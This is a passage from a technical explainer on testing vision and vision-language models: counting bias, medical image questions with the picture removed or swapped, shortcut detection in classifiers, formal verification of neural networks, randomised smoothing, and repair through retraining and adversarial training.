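Training on edited pictures could raise the score without improving the model's use of images in general. VLMBias is public, and similar pictures are easy to make. *HoloCount* (2026), a broader counting benchmark, takes facts such as "spider, legs, 8", changes the number, usually by one to three, and has Gemini draw the result. People then check the pictures. A developer could make training pictures the same way.

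Every animal in VLMBias has exactly one extra leg, so a model could score 100% on these images by adding one to the usual number of legs, without counting the legs in the picture. Testers can detect this shortcut by also including ordinary animals, animals missing a leg and animals with two extra legs.

Ordinary pictures also need to stay in the test, to catch a model that overcorrects and treats unaltered pictures as altered. Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have done this on the optical illusions. It was right for 65.91% of the altered versions, the highest score of the five models, but only 42.68% of the originals, the lowest.

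## Medical image questions with the picture removed or swapped

A model can sometimes answer a medical exam question about an image correctly without seeing the image, because the question and answer options contain enough clues. In 2025, a team at Microsoft Research measured how often this happens by running five stress tests on leading vision-language models. The questions came from quizzes published by the medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM).

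### Removing the picture

The team first removed the pictures from 1,141 JAMA questions and 743 NEJM questions and left the text unchanged. Clinicians who rated the quizzes found that many JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone, so a sound model could still do well on those. The team then repeated the test on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the picture. A sound model should decline to answer these, or be right about 20% of the time if it has to choose one of the five options.

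Each cell gives the accuracy with the picture, then without it.

| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 NEJM questions that need the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% / 82.9% | 80.9% / 67.6% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% / 74.9% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% / 82.7% | 80.9% / 67.0% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% / 78.4% | 75.9% / 66.5% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% / 68.9% | 66.9% / 37.3% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

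GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly (37.7%). Guessing would get about 35 right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so luck can't explain the result. The questions must either contain a clue that the clinicians missed or have appeared in GPT-5's training data.

GPT-4o got only six right because it mostly refused to answer, often asking the user to describe the image. The team considered this the appropriate response, but a count of right answers treats a refusal as an error. Their overall robustness score handles refusals inconsistently. It includes a penalty between 0 and 1 for each test. On the full JAMA and NEJM sets, the penalty is the average fall in accuracy when the picture disappears, which comes to 0.07 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for GPT-4o. On the 175 questions, it is

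max(0, a − 20) / 80

where a is the percentage of right answers without the picture. That gives GPT-5 a penalty of 0.22 and GPT-4o none. GPT-4o therefore loses points for refusing in one test and gets a perfect score for the same behaviour in the other.

A newer benchmark, RadLE 2.0, avoids this by giving "I don't know" zero points and subtracting points for confident errors. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it tested 16 models, including several released in 2026, on 200 radiology cases. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model before penalties but did not have the highest score. RadLE's developers found that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often. RadLE tests whether a model recognises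 a case it can't diagnose. Every case included its pictures, though, so a model could do well and still overlook a missing picture.

### Reordering and replacing the answer options

The next two tests used the same 175 questions and changed the answer options. Putting the options in a new order is an invariance test, since the right diagnosis is still on the list. Replacing wrong options with other diseases also leaves the right answer unchanged, but it can make the question easier or harder. GPT-5's results were:

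| Answer options | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Same options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced by "unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| One wrong option replaced by another disease | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two replaced | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three replaced | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The team attributed the drop after reordering to models relying on the position of the right answer, but the evidence for this is rather weak. GPT-5 lost ten questions out of 175, o4-mini lost none, and some answers would probably change if the same question were asked again. A model that had memorised only the letter of each answer would have fallen to about 20% accuracy, so most of GPT-5's advantage over guessing must come from the content of the options.

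Without the picture, a sound model should choose "unknown" when that is an option, so its score for the original diagnosis should fall towards zero. GPT-5's score rose by five points. A model that never chooses "unknown" has four diagnoses to guess from instead of five, which raises its chance of picking the original one from 20% to 25%. The rise is therefore about what one would expect if GPT-5 ignored the new option.

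The fall to 20% when all four wrong options were replaced is more informative. Three of the other models also ended at between 17% and 20%, which is close to chance, and GPT-4o refused to answer throughout. The clue therefore seems to be in the original set of options. Perhaps some of the wrong ones were easy to rule out, for instance because a photo quiz is unlikely to be about a disease with no visible signs.

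Memorisation would also explain these results, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. One of the published examples has no patient description, only "What is the diagnosis?" and five diseases. Three of the five models chose the right one, dermatomyositis, without the picture, and chose it again after the options were reordered. Only the list of diseases identifies this question, so replacing the wrong options would also stop a model from recognising it if the model had memorised it.

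With the picture, GPT-5 improved to 90.9%. The team interpreted this as models relying more on the picture when the text contains fewer shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that the new options were easier to rule out by looking at the picture. Quiz writers presumably choose wrong answers that resemble the disease in the photo, while a replacement may sound plausible but look nothing like it.

In another study, reported in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, small changes to the answer choices cut some models' accuracy from 80% to 42%. The study used 68 questions from one exam, and one of its researchers cautioned that the results didn't fully show what the models could do.

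### Swapping the picture

For the last test, the team replaced the picture in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that made a different option correct. They searched Google for an image of the same type and body part that showed one of the other listed diseases, and checked by hand that it matched its label. This is a sensitivity test like the swapped yield sign, so a sound model should switch to the new diagnosis.

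| Model | Original picture | Swapped picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

The team concluded that the models relied on memorised links between pictures and answers. But GPT-5 followed the new picture about half the time after the swap, so it was using pictures to some extent. A model that ignored the picture and repeated the old answer would have scored 0%, and one that guessed would have scored 20%.

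The sample is also small. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of answers out of 120, so each question probably contributed three answers, but answers to the same question aren't independent. If we treat the two columns as separate samples of 40 questions, GPT-5's true drop could be anywhere from about 12 to 51 points, so a drop is likely but its size is very uncertain.

The new pictures may have been harder to diagnose than the originals. Journal editors choose photos that show a disease well, while a correctly labelled image from a web search may not. In one published example, the original picture showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. The team replaced it with a picture of a cerebral aneurysm, and all five models answered "Paget disease", which was neither the old answer nor the new one. This error looks more like the result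 of a misleading picture than of a memorised answer.

The published examples cover nine swapped pictures and five models, giving 45 answers in total. Of these, 18 were right, 12 repeated the old diagnosis and 15 were wrong in some other way. If the 27 wrong answers had been spread evenly over the four wrong options, about seven would have matched the old diagnosis. So the models may be somewhat biased towards the old answer, though much less than with Vo and colleagues' pictures, where about nine in ten wrong answers gave the usual count. The team picked these examples as illustrations, so they may not be typical of all 40 questions.

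Memorisation could have widened the gap by raising the score on the original pictures. If GPT-5 had seen some of them with their answers in training, its 83.3% would overstate how well it reads an unfamiliar picture, and 51.7% might be closer to its real ability.

A tester could check both explanations by swapping in a different picture of the *same* disease, also from a web search, so that the right answer stays the same. If GPT-5 scored about 52% on those pictures too, the drop would come from harder or unfamiliar images rather than a tendency to repeat the old answer.

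### A fault in the exam or in the model?

When a model answers a question correctly without the picture, this shows that the question can be answered from the text, but not how the model answers when the picture is there. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *MIRAGE* by training a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray exam, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists hadn't trained on thousands of the exam's own questions, so this isn't a fair comparison of medical skill. But an exam that a model can top without any images is a poor measure of how well other models read them.

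Asadi and colleagues also removed the images or videos from six existing benchmarks, three of them medical, and tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They divided each model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. The ratio averaged 70% to 80% across the models, and the medical benchmarks tended to have the highest ratios. By the same measure, GPT-5 retained 57% of its accuracy on the Microsoft team's 175 questions. The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% with the picture and guesses among five options without it would have a ratio of 40%, even if the text of the questions contained no clues.

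Some of these clues are hard for exam writers to find. A common way to screen questions is to tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and drop the questions it gets right. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to guess this way, it was less accurate than when they left out the image without mentioning it. This screening would therefore keep some questions that the model can answer from the text. Mentioning the dataset's name also raised accuracy, which suggests that models had learned something about these exams in training.

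Describing a missing picture, on the other hand, is a fault in the model, and improving the exam would not fix it. Asadi and colleagues asked questions about missing images in 20 categories, and on average the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of their answers. With the extra instructions that are common in exams, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it often named serious conditions, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photo failed to upload could get such an answer with no sign that the photo was missing.

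*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes a variant that replaces the picture in each of 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. The model still receives an image, but one with no medical information, so the test separates failure to detect a missing upload from failure to detect that there is nothing to diagnose.

Comparing average accuracy with and without pictures can hide a lot of movement in the answers. *JMed48k*, a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams for medical professions, therefore tracks each question separately. *JMed48k* (2026) defines the net effect of the pictures as

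Δ = p₁₀ − p₀₁

where p₁₀ is the share of questions that a model gets right only with the picture, and p₀₁ the share it gets right only without it. Suppose one model has shares of 15% and 2%, and another has 30% and 17%. Both gain 13 points from the pictures, but for the second model the pictures also spoil many answers that were right without them. Across 20 models, the proprietary ones had a large p₁₀ and a small p₀₁, which is what one would hope for. Models specialised for medicine showed a different pattern. On questions whose answer choices appeared only inside the picture, they did no better than guessing.

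Small open models also rely on the text, though less successfully. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), removing the image cut Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 53.9% to 36.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two other models fell to 21.9%, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position. A score near chance can therefore come from position bias as well as from random guessing.

Question writers can remove most of the textual clues to the answer. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy without the images fell close to chance. Even there, the medical model MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when the image was missing. It was therefore right on nearly all the healthy scans and wrong on most of the others, so a tester who looked only at the healthy scans would have thought it did very well.

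### Edited images and dedicated medical classifiers

Many hospital systems are image classifiers trained for one diagnosis. They receive no question or answer options, so any shortcut has to be in the image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported one such case in their 2021 paper on chest X-rays, "AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal", which is cited in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023).

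Researchers test such image classifiers by editing single features, because removing the whole image would leave nothing to test and swapping in another patient's would change hundreds of features at once. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies this method to a shortcut that the researchers planted in the training data. They trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on sets of X-rays in which the disease was linked to the view from which the X-ray was taken, at ten strengths from 0.50 to 0.95. They then used a generative model to change the view in each test image and counted how often the classifier's answer changed.

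The answer changed more often as the planted link got stronger, while ordinary alterations of the same images had a small, steady effect. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. With a strong link, AUC on the edited images fell towards 0.5, no better than guessing, but it declined more slowly on the originals. A hospital that tested only on unedited X-rays could have missed much of the problem. Faint traces left by the image generator might account for some of the changed answers, but they wouldn't explain why more answers changed as the planted link got stronger.

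In real classifiers nobody knows the shortcut in advance, so someone has to interpret the edits. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues audited five skin classifiers by having a generative model edit images and dermatologists assess which features had changed. A doctor can tell whether a feature such as a darker patch or a different background is medically relevant, which a drop from 83.3% to 51.7% doesn't show. The drawback is that the result depends on both the image editor and the doctors.

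*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) proposes a way to test such audits. The researchers trained some classifiers to detect a single known feature of skin images, so a sound audit should identify that feature. As a control, they trained another on shuffled labels, which leave no real feature to find. The Microsoft team's swap test would benefit from a similar control, such as a model known to read the pictures correctly, because a low score from that model would mean the swapped pictures were flawed.

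## Proving that no counterexample exists within a set range

The tests described so far, including edited X-rays and skin photos, can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. A verification tool, or verifier, tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a limited range. It searches the range for a counterexample, and will either find one, prove that none exists, or time out without an answer.

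### Checking every possible rotation

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) describes VeriVis, the DeepXplore team's verifier for changes such as rotation. An angle can take infinitely many values, but a photo has a finite number of pixels, so many angles produce exactly the same image.

Suppose a program rotates a photo by finding where each new pixel lies in the original and copying the nearest original pixel. For a pixel 10 steps to the right of the centre, a rotation by θ shifts the position it copies from by 10 · sin θ steps up or down. Rounded to a whole number, this shift is 0 until θ reaches 2.9°, then 1 until 8.6°, then 2, so the pixel can take only three values between 0° and 10°. The whole image changes only at angles where at least one pixel switches. By a rough count, a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has fewer than a million such angles between 0° and 10°.

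A verifier can produce and run the network on each of these images. If every answer is right, this proves that no counterexample exists at any angle from 0° to 10°. Software that blends neighbouring pixels would produce many more distinct images.

This method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on systems whose weights are secret. Pei and colleagues used VeriVis to check fifteen vision systems, five of them commercial online services, against twelve requirements, including ones for rotation, blurring and brightness. On average, VeriVis verified about 31.7% of the test images, and it found up to 64.8 times more violations than gradient-based search. The second figure probably overstates the difference in distinct faults, because a network that fails at every angle between 8° and 9° has one weakness but produces thousands of violations.

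Enumerating the possible images works for rotation because a single number, the angle, controls the whole change. It is infeasible for noise that alters each pixel separately, because there are far too many images to check.

### Bounding the output

For noise, a verifier calculates limits on the network's output over the whole range at once. Most of these calculations deal with a unit called a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and the output

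y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1

Suppose y is the score for "stop" minus the score for "yield", so the answer is "stop" when y is positive. The original photo has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The verifier has to show that y stays positive for every x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and every x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, so the first ReLU's output does too. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.2. The lowest y consistent with these intervals is 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. This bound is inconclusive because it combines two cases that can't occur together. The first ReLU outputs 0 only if both pixels are 0.5, and the second outputs 0.2 only if x₁ is 0.7.

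A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels. For inputs z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. The first ReLU simply equals x₁ − x₂, which is never negative here. Substituting both gives

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0, when both pixels are 0.5. That is closer, but it still doesn't prove that y is positive.

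The verifier can now split the problem according to whether the second unit is active:

- If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the second ReLU returns 0. Then y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ + x₂ is above 1, the second ReLU returns x₁ + x₂ − 1. Then y = 1.1 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.1.

Every permitted image falls into one of these cases, so y is always at least 0.1 and the answer is always "stop".

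In branch and bound, the verifier bounds the output y and stops if the bound shows that y cannot be negative. Otherwise, it splits the problem and bounds each part. If it finds an input with a negative y, that input is a counterexample. Thirty undecided units could require over a billion cases, so a practical verifier needs good bounds to settle most branches early.

### From Reluplex to current verifiers

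*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was an early breakthrough. Once a verifier fixes each ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can search it for a counterexample. Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would be far too slow, so Reluplex lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a solution, then repairs them. It splits a unit into the two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

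Researchers have tested verifiers on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster hardware accounts for part of this gain.

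Much of the rest comes from straight-line bounds like the one above, which graphics processors can calculate for many branches at once. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, developed from a 2018 method called CROWN. For an undecided unit, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z), and the verifier adjusts the slope α to get the best final bound. Its β part uses the condition that defines a branch, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, to tighten the bounds within that branch. Later additions handle functions other than ReLU and rule out combinations of branches.

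### What verifiers could solve in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2026, as it had in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven verifiers. Thirteen entered in 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

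That share says little about vision models, since almost a third of the problems involved one pair of small text classifiers. α,β-CROWN's results on several sets of image problems were more varied:

| Networks | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photos | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, TinyImageNet photos | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
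| ResNets, CIFAR-100 photos | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 photos | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and their noise limit was 1 out of 255, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. Transformers use attention, which involves exponentials and products that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Vision-language models also use attention, but with billions of parameters, so such bounds are far from covering them.

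The shares also don't estimate how often such networks are robust, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer problems exclude images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify. The transformer problems also exclude images on which a gradient search had found an adversarial example.

One entrant, SuperSimple, runs projected gradient descent and then computes straight-line bounds, without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. On CIFAR-100, both found 33 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved nothing. So a gradient search finds most of the counterexamples that can be found in these problems, and branch and bound mainly helps by settling the cases where the search finds none.

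SoundnessBench is a set of problems with planted counterexamples designed to be hard for gradient search to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Certified accuracy

A developer can run a verifier on a whole test set and report certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof for every permitted change. This is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas an attack such as AutoAttack gives an upper bound. Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks trained to be easy to verify, each checked on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of them were:

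| Network and noise limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The results show which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust. The first network looks more robust than the wider one, but if all the timeouts turned out to be safe, the wider one would score higher, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%.

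Training a network so that its robustness can be proved also lowers its accuracy. At a limit of 8/255, the network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about twice the certified figure in the table. Some of that gap may be real weakness that AutoAttack missed. Most of it probably comes from training networks to be easy to bound, which makes them simpler and less accurate on unaltered photos.

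### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers usually don't know the right result in advance. If one verifier reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the supposed counterexample. If the output breaks the requirement, the proof was wrong.

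SobolBox samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a requirement holds if nothing it found comes close to a violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. On 21 problems about generated road images, the best verifiers found 12 counterexamples. SobolBox found 10 and received two penalties, which suggests that it wrongly declared the other two problems safe.

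The penalties of other entrants are harder to interpret because the count combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955 penalties, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, ACT ten and α,β-CROWN one. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved problems, had no penalties. Its developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, write it over two months.

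A verifier can avoid penalties even if some of its proofs are wrong, because only a valid counterexample can expose a false proof. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best verifier reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. But the organisers of that set had removed the images with known adversarial examples. They warn that the set may fail to reveal false proofs, so ACT's result could reflect a real advance or a bug.

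A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every step, so a score difference that is 0.00001 in theory may be negative in practice. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted range, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the range. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another verifier's proof.

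In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to be required to supply proofs that others can check. Competitions for conventional software already do something similar. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers a contest that also ranks validators, which are programs that check the evidence a verifier provides.

### Randomised smoothing

Bounds tend to loosen with every layer, which makes large networks hard to verify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by changing the classifier. They built a smoothed classifier, g, from an ordinary one, f. The smoothed classifier adds different random noise to many copies of the photo, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

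Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same answer for every image within a distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

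The formula works because a small change to the photo moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. If the change has length d, the probability of the top class cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With the numbers above, this lower bound reaches one half at d = 0.64, so no smaller change can make another class more probable. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside f, so the method works for a network of any size.

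The certificate is statistical because nobody knows p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each photo and used a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. Up to one certificate in a thousand could therefore be wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.99993, so R is only about 3.8σ. A larger radius requires stronger noise, which makes the photos harder to classify.

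"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.5. The radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Within it, an attacker could change one value by 127 steps out of 255, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour photo by about a third of a step. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a distance of about 12, far outside the certified radius.

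### Is the range the right requirement?

Each of these proofs covers only a range around a particular image. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass could have a valid proof for every photo of a cow in a meadow and still fail to recognise cows photographed elsewhere.

A range can also be much narrower than its description suggests. The MetaRoom competition problems concern a robot's camera that moves slightly indoors. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 requirements, but typical movements were a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025°. A real robot's camera will shake more than that. The problems also give each pixel its own interval, independent of the other pixels, so the verifier has to cover many images that no camera movement could produce.

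If the range is too wide, the proof may enforce the wrong answer, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with handwritten digits.

ACAS Xu avoids some of these difficulties because its five inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can state what the advice should be whenever the other aircraft is far away and slow, and a verifier can check that whole region instead of only the areas around a few examples. For a vision model, nobody can define the region of pixel values that show a distant aircraft.

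Verification has also been tried on generated road images. A generator network receives a distance and four other numbers and draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Of the 21 problems, α,β-CROWN proved eight and found counterexamples for 12.

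A proof of this kind covers pictures that differ in visible ways, not just in faint noise. But it covers only what the generator can draw, which may not include an overturned lorry. The generator also acts as the oracle. If it draws a vehicle at 20 metres when given 30, and the second network correctly estimates 20, the verifier will wrongly report a counterexample.

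## From failed tests to repair and release

When a test of conventional software produces a counterexample, a programmer reproduces the failure, finds the fault, fixes it, reruns the test suite and decides whether to release the program. For the binary search with the planted bug, this could take five minutes, because the failure recurs on every run and the fix changes only one number.

The same steps apply to a vision model, but each is less certain. Suppose a classifier recognises an upright handwritten 4 but returns "9" when a tester tilts the digit by 40°. People still read the tilted digit as a 4, so it is a counterexample.

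### Reproducing the failure and locating the fault

To reproduce the error, the tester needs the exact altered image. If the noise is faint, this means storing the exact pixel values, because JPEG compression can change them. The network's weights and arithmetic also have to match those used in the original test. Developers often convert a finished network to less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), warns that this conversion can affect robustness and recommends checking afterwards that the network still meets its thresholds.

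Locating the fault is harder because no single line of code is to blame. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, reviewed five testing techniques and ran two of them, metamorphic testing and mutation testing, on MNIST's handwritten digits. Mutation testing makes slightly damaged copies of a program, called mutants, and checks whether the tests notice the damage. Each technique gives the tester something different:

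| Technique | What the tester gets | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | Two related images whose answers break a rule | Which answer is wrong, if not both |
| Differential testing | An image on which several networks disagree | Which network is wrong |
| Adversarial testing | A misclassified image close to a correctly classified one | How often such images occur in use |
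| Combinatorial testing | A count of the combinations of values that the tests cover | Whether the outputs are correct, without a separate oracle |
| Mutation testing | Damaged networks that the tests fail to notice | Whether the undamaged network is correct |

None of the five gives a cause, but the metamorphic experiment shows how a tester can look for one by attempting a repair, which a programmer would normally do only after finding the cause. A network trained on ordinary digits got 99.26% of them right, but only 74.99% when Ahuja and colleagues set the rotation to 60°. When they trained on rotated digits, accuracy on rotated digits rose to 98.80%. The network could evidently learn to read rotated digits, so it probably failed at first because its training data lacked them.

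Some faults are in ordinary code, such as the training program, and a programmer can fix them in the usual way. Ahuja and colleagues cite earlier work in which metamorphic relations detected an average of 71% of such bugs in image classifiers. They consider that rate far too low for safety-critical systems.

### Retraining on the failed cases

The obvious repair is to add altered images to the training data. Ahuja and colleagues tried this with four kinds of change, at several strengths. Some of their results were:

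| Change | Altered digits, before retraining | Altered digits, after | Ordinary digits, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 60° | 74.99% | 98.80% | 99.06% |
| Shift, 0.2 of the image | 56.11% | 98.64% | 98.96% |
| Shift, 0.5 of the image | 17.00% | 86.82% | 98.14% |
| Shear, 45° | 91.63% | 98.92% | 99.23% |
| Zoom, factor 0.5 to 1.5 | 90.24% | 98.81% | 99.26% |
| Zoom, factor 2.5 to 3.5 | 23.56% | 97.18% | 17.21% |

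Most of these repairs worked well and had few drawbacks. A shift of half the image can push much of a digit out of view, so some of the remaining errors in that row may be on invalid inputs.

In the last row, the retrained network read the zoomed digits almost perfectly but got five out of six ordinary ones wrong. The zoom range from 2.5 to 3.5 doesn't include 1, so the new training data probably contained no digits of normal size. A harness that reran only the failed tests would have reported the repair as a success.

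Failures also combine when an image is changed in two ways at once. Ahuja and colleagues tested rotation and shift together, though two rows of their published results appear to be in the wrong order. With those rows swapped, accuracy with a 60° rotation and a 0.2 shift was 39.07%. If the two changes acted independently, we would expect about 42%, which is the product of their separate accuracies divided by the accuracy on ordinary digits. Their effects are therefore almost independent here. Training on the combination raised accuracy to 96.79%.

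### Training against the worst perturbation

Nobody can prepare a fixed set of adversarial noise in advance, because the most harmful noise depends on the network's weights, and those change throughout training. Mądry and colleagues therefore put the search inside the training. They looked for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part, the attack, searches for the permitted perturbation δ that gives photo x the highest loss. E averages that loss over the data, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimize that average.

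The program takes a small batch of training photos, runs the gradient search on each for seven steps, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed photos. Suppose a photo of a dog has a loss of 0.1, but its worst perturbed version has a loss of 2.3. Ordinary training would teach the model little more from this photo, but adversarial training updates the weights to reduce the loss of 2.3. After the update, different noise may raise the loss most, so the next search starts from scratch. Each update needs one gradient calculation and the search adds seven more, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

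Under certain conditions, Danskin's theorem implies that updating a network's weights to lower the loss on the worst perturbed photo also lowers the worst-case loss. Those conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, and the search finds the worst photo only approximately. Mądry and colleagues instead relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

How well adversarial training repairs a network depends on the search method used to generate the training images. A network trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method and a large noise limit learned to handle that method's noise but had no resistance to projected gradient descent, and it also did poorly on unaltered images. Network size also matters. Some small networks that could learn the task by ordinary training failed to learn it under adversarial training and returned the same class for every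 image.

### What adversarial training costs

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits only slightly, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the network still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, the same method lowered accuracy on unaltered images by nearly eight percentage points.

*VanillaBench* shows that a loss of that size is typical. The table gives the average change in accuracy on unaltered photos, using only robust networks for which an ordinary network of the same design had a published score. All date from 2024 or earlier.

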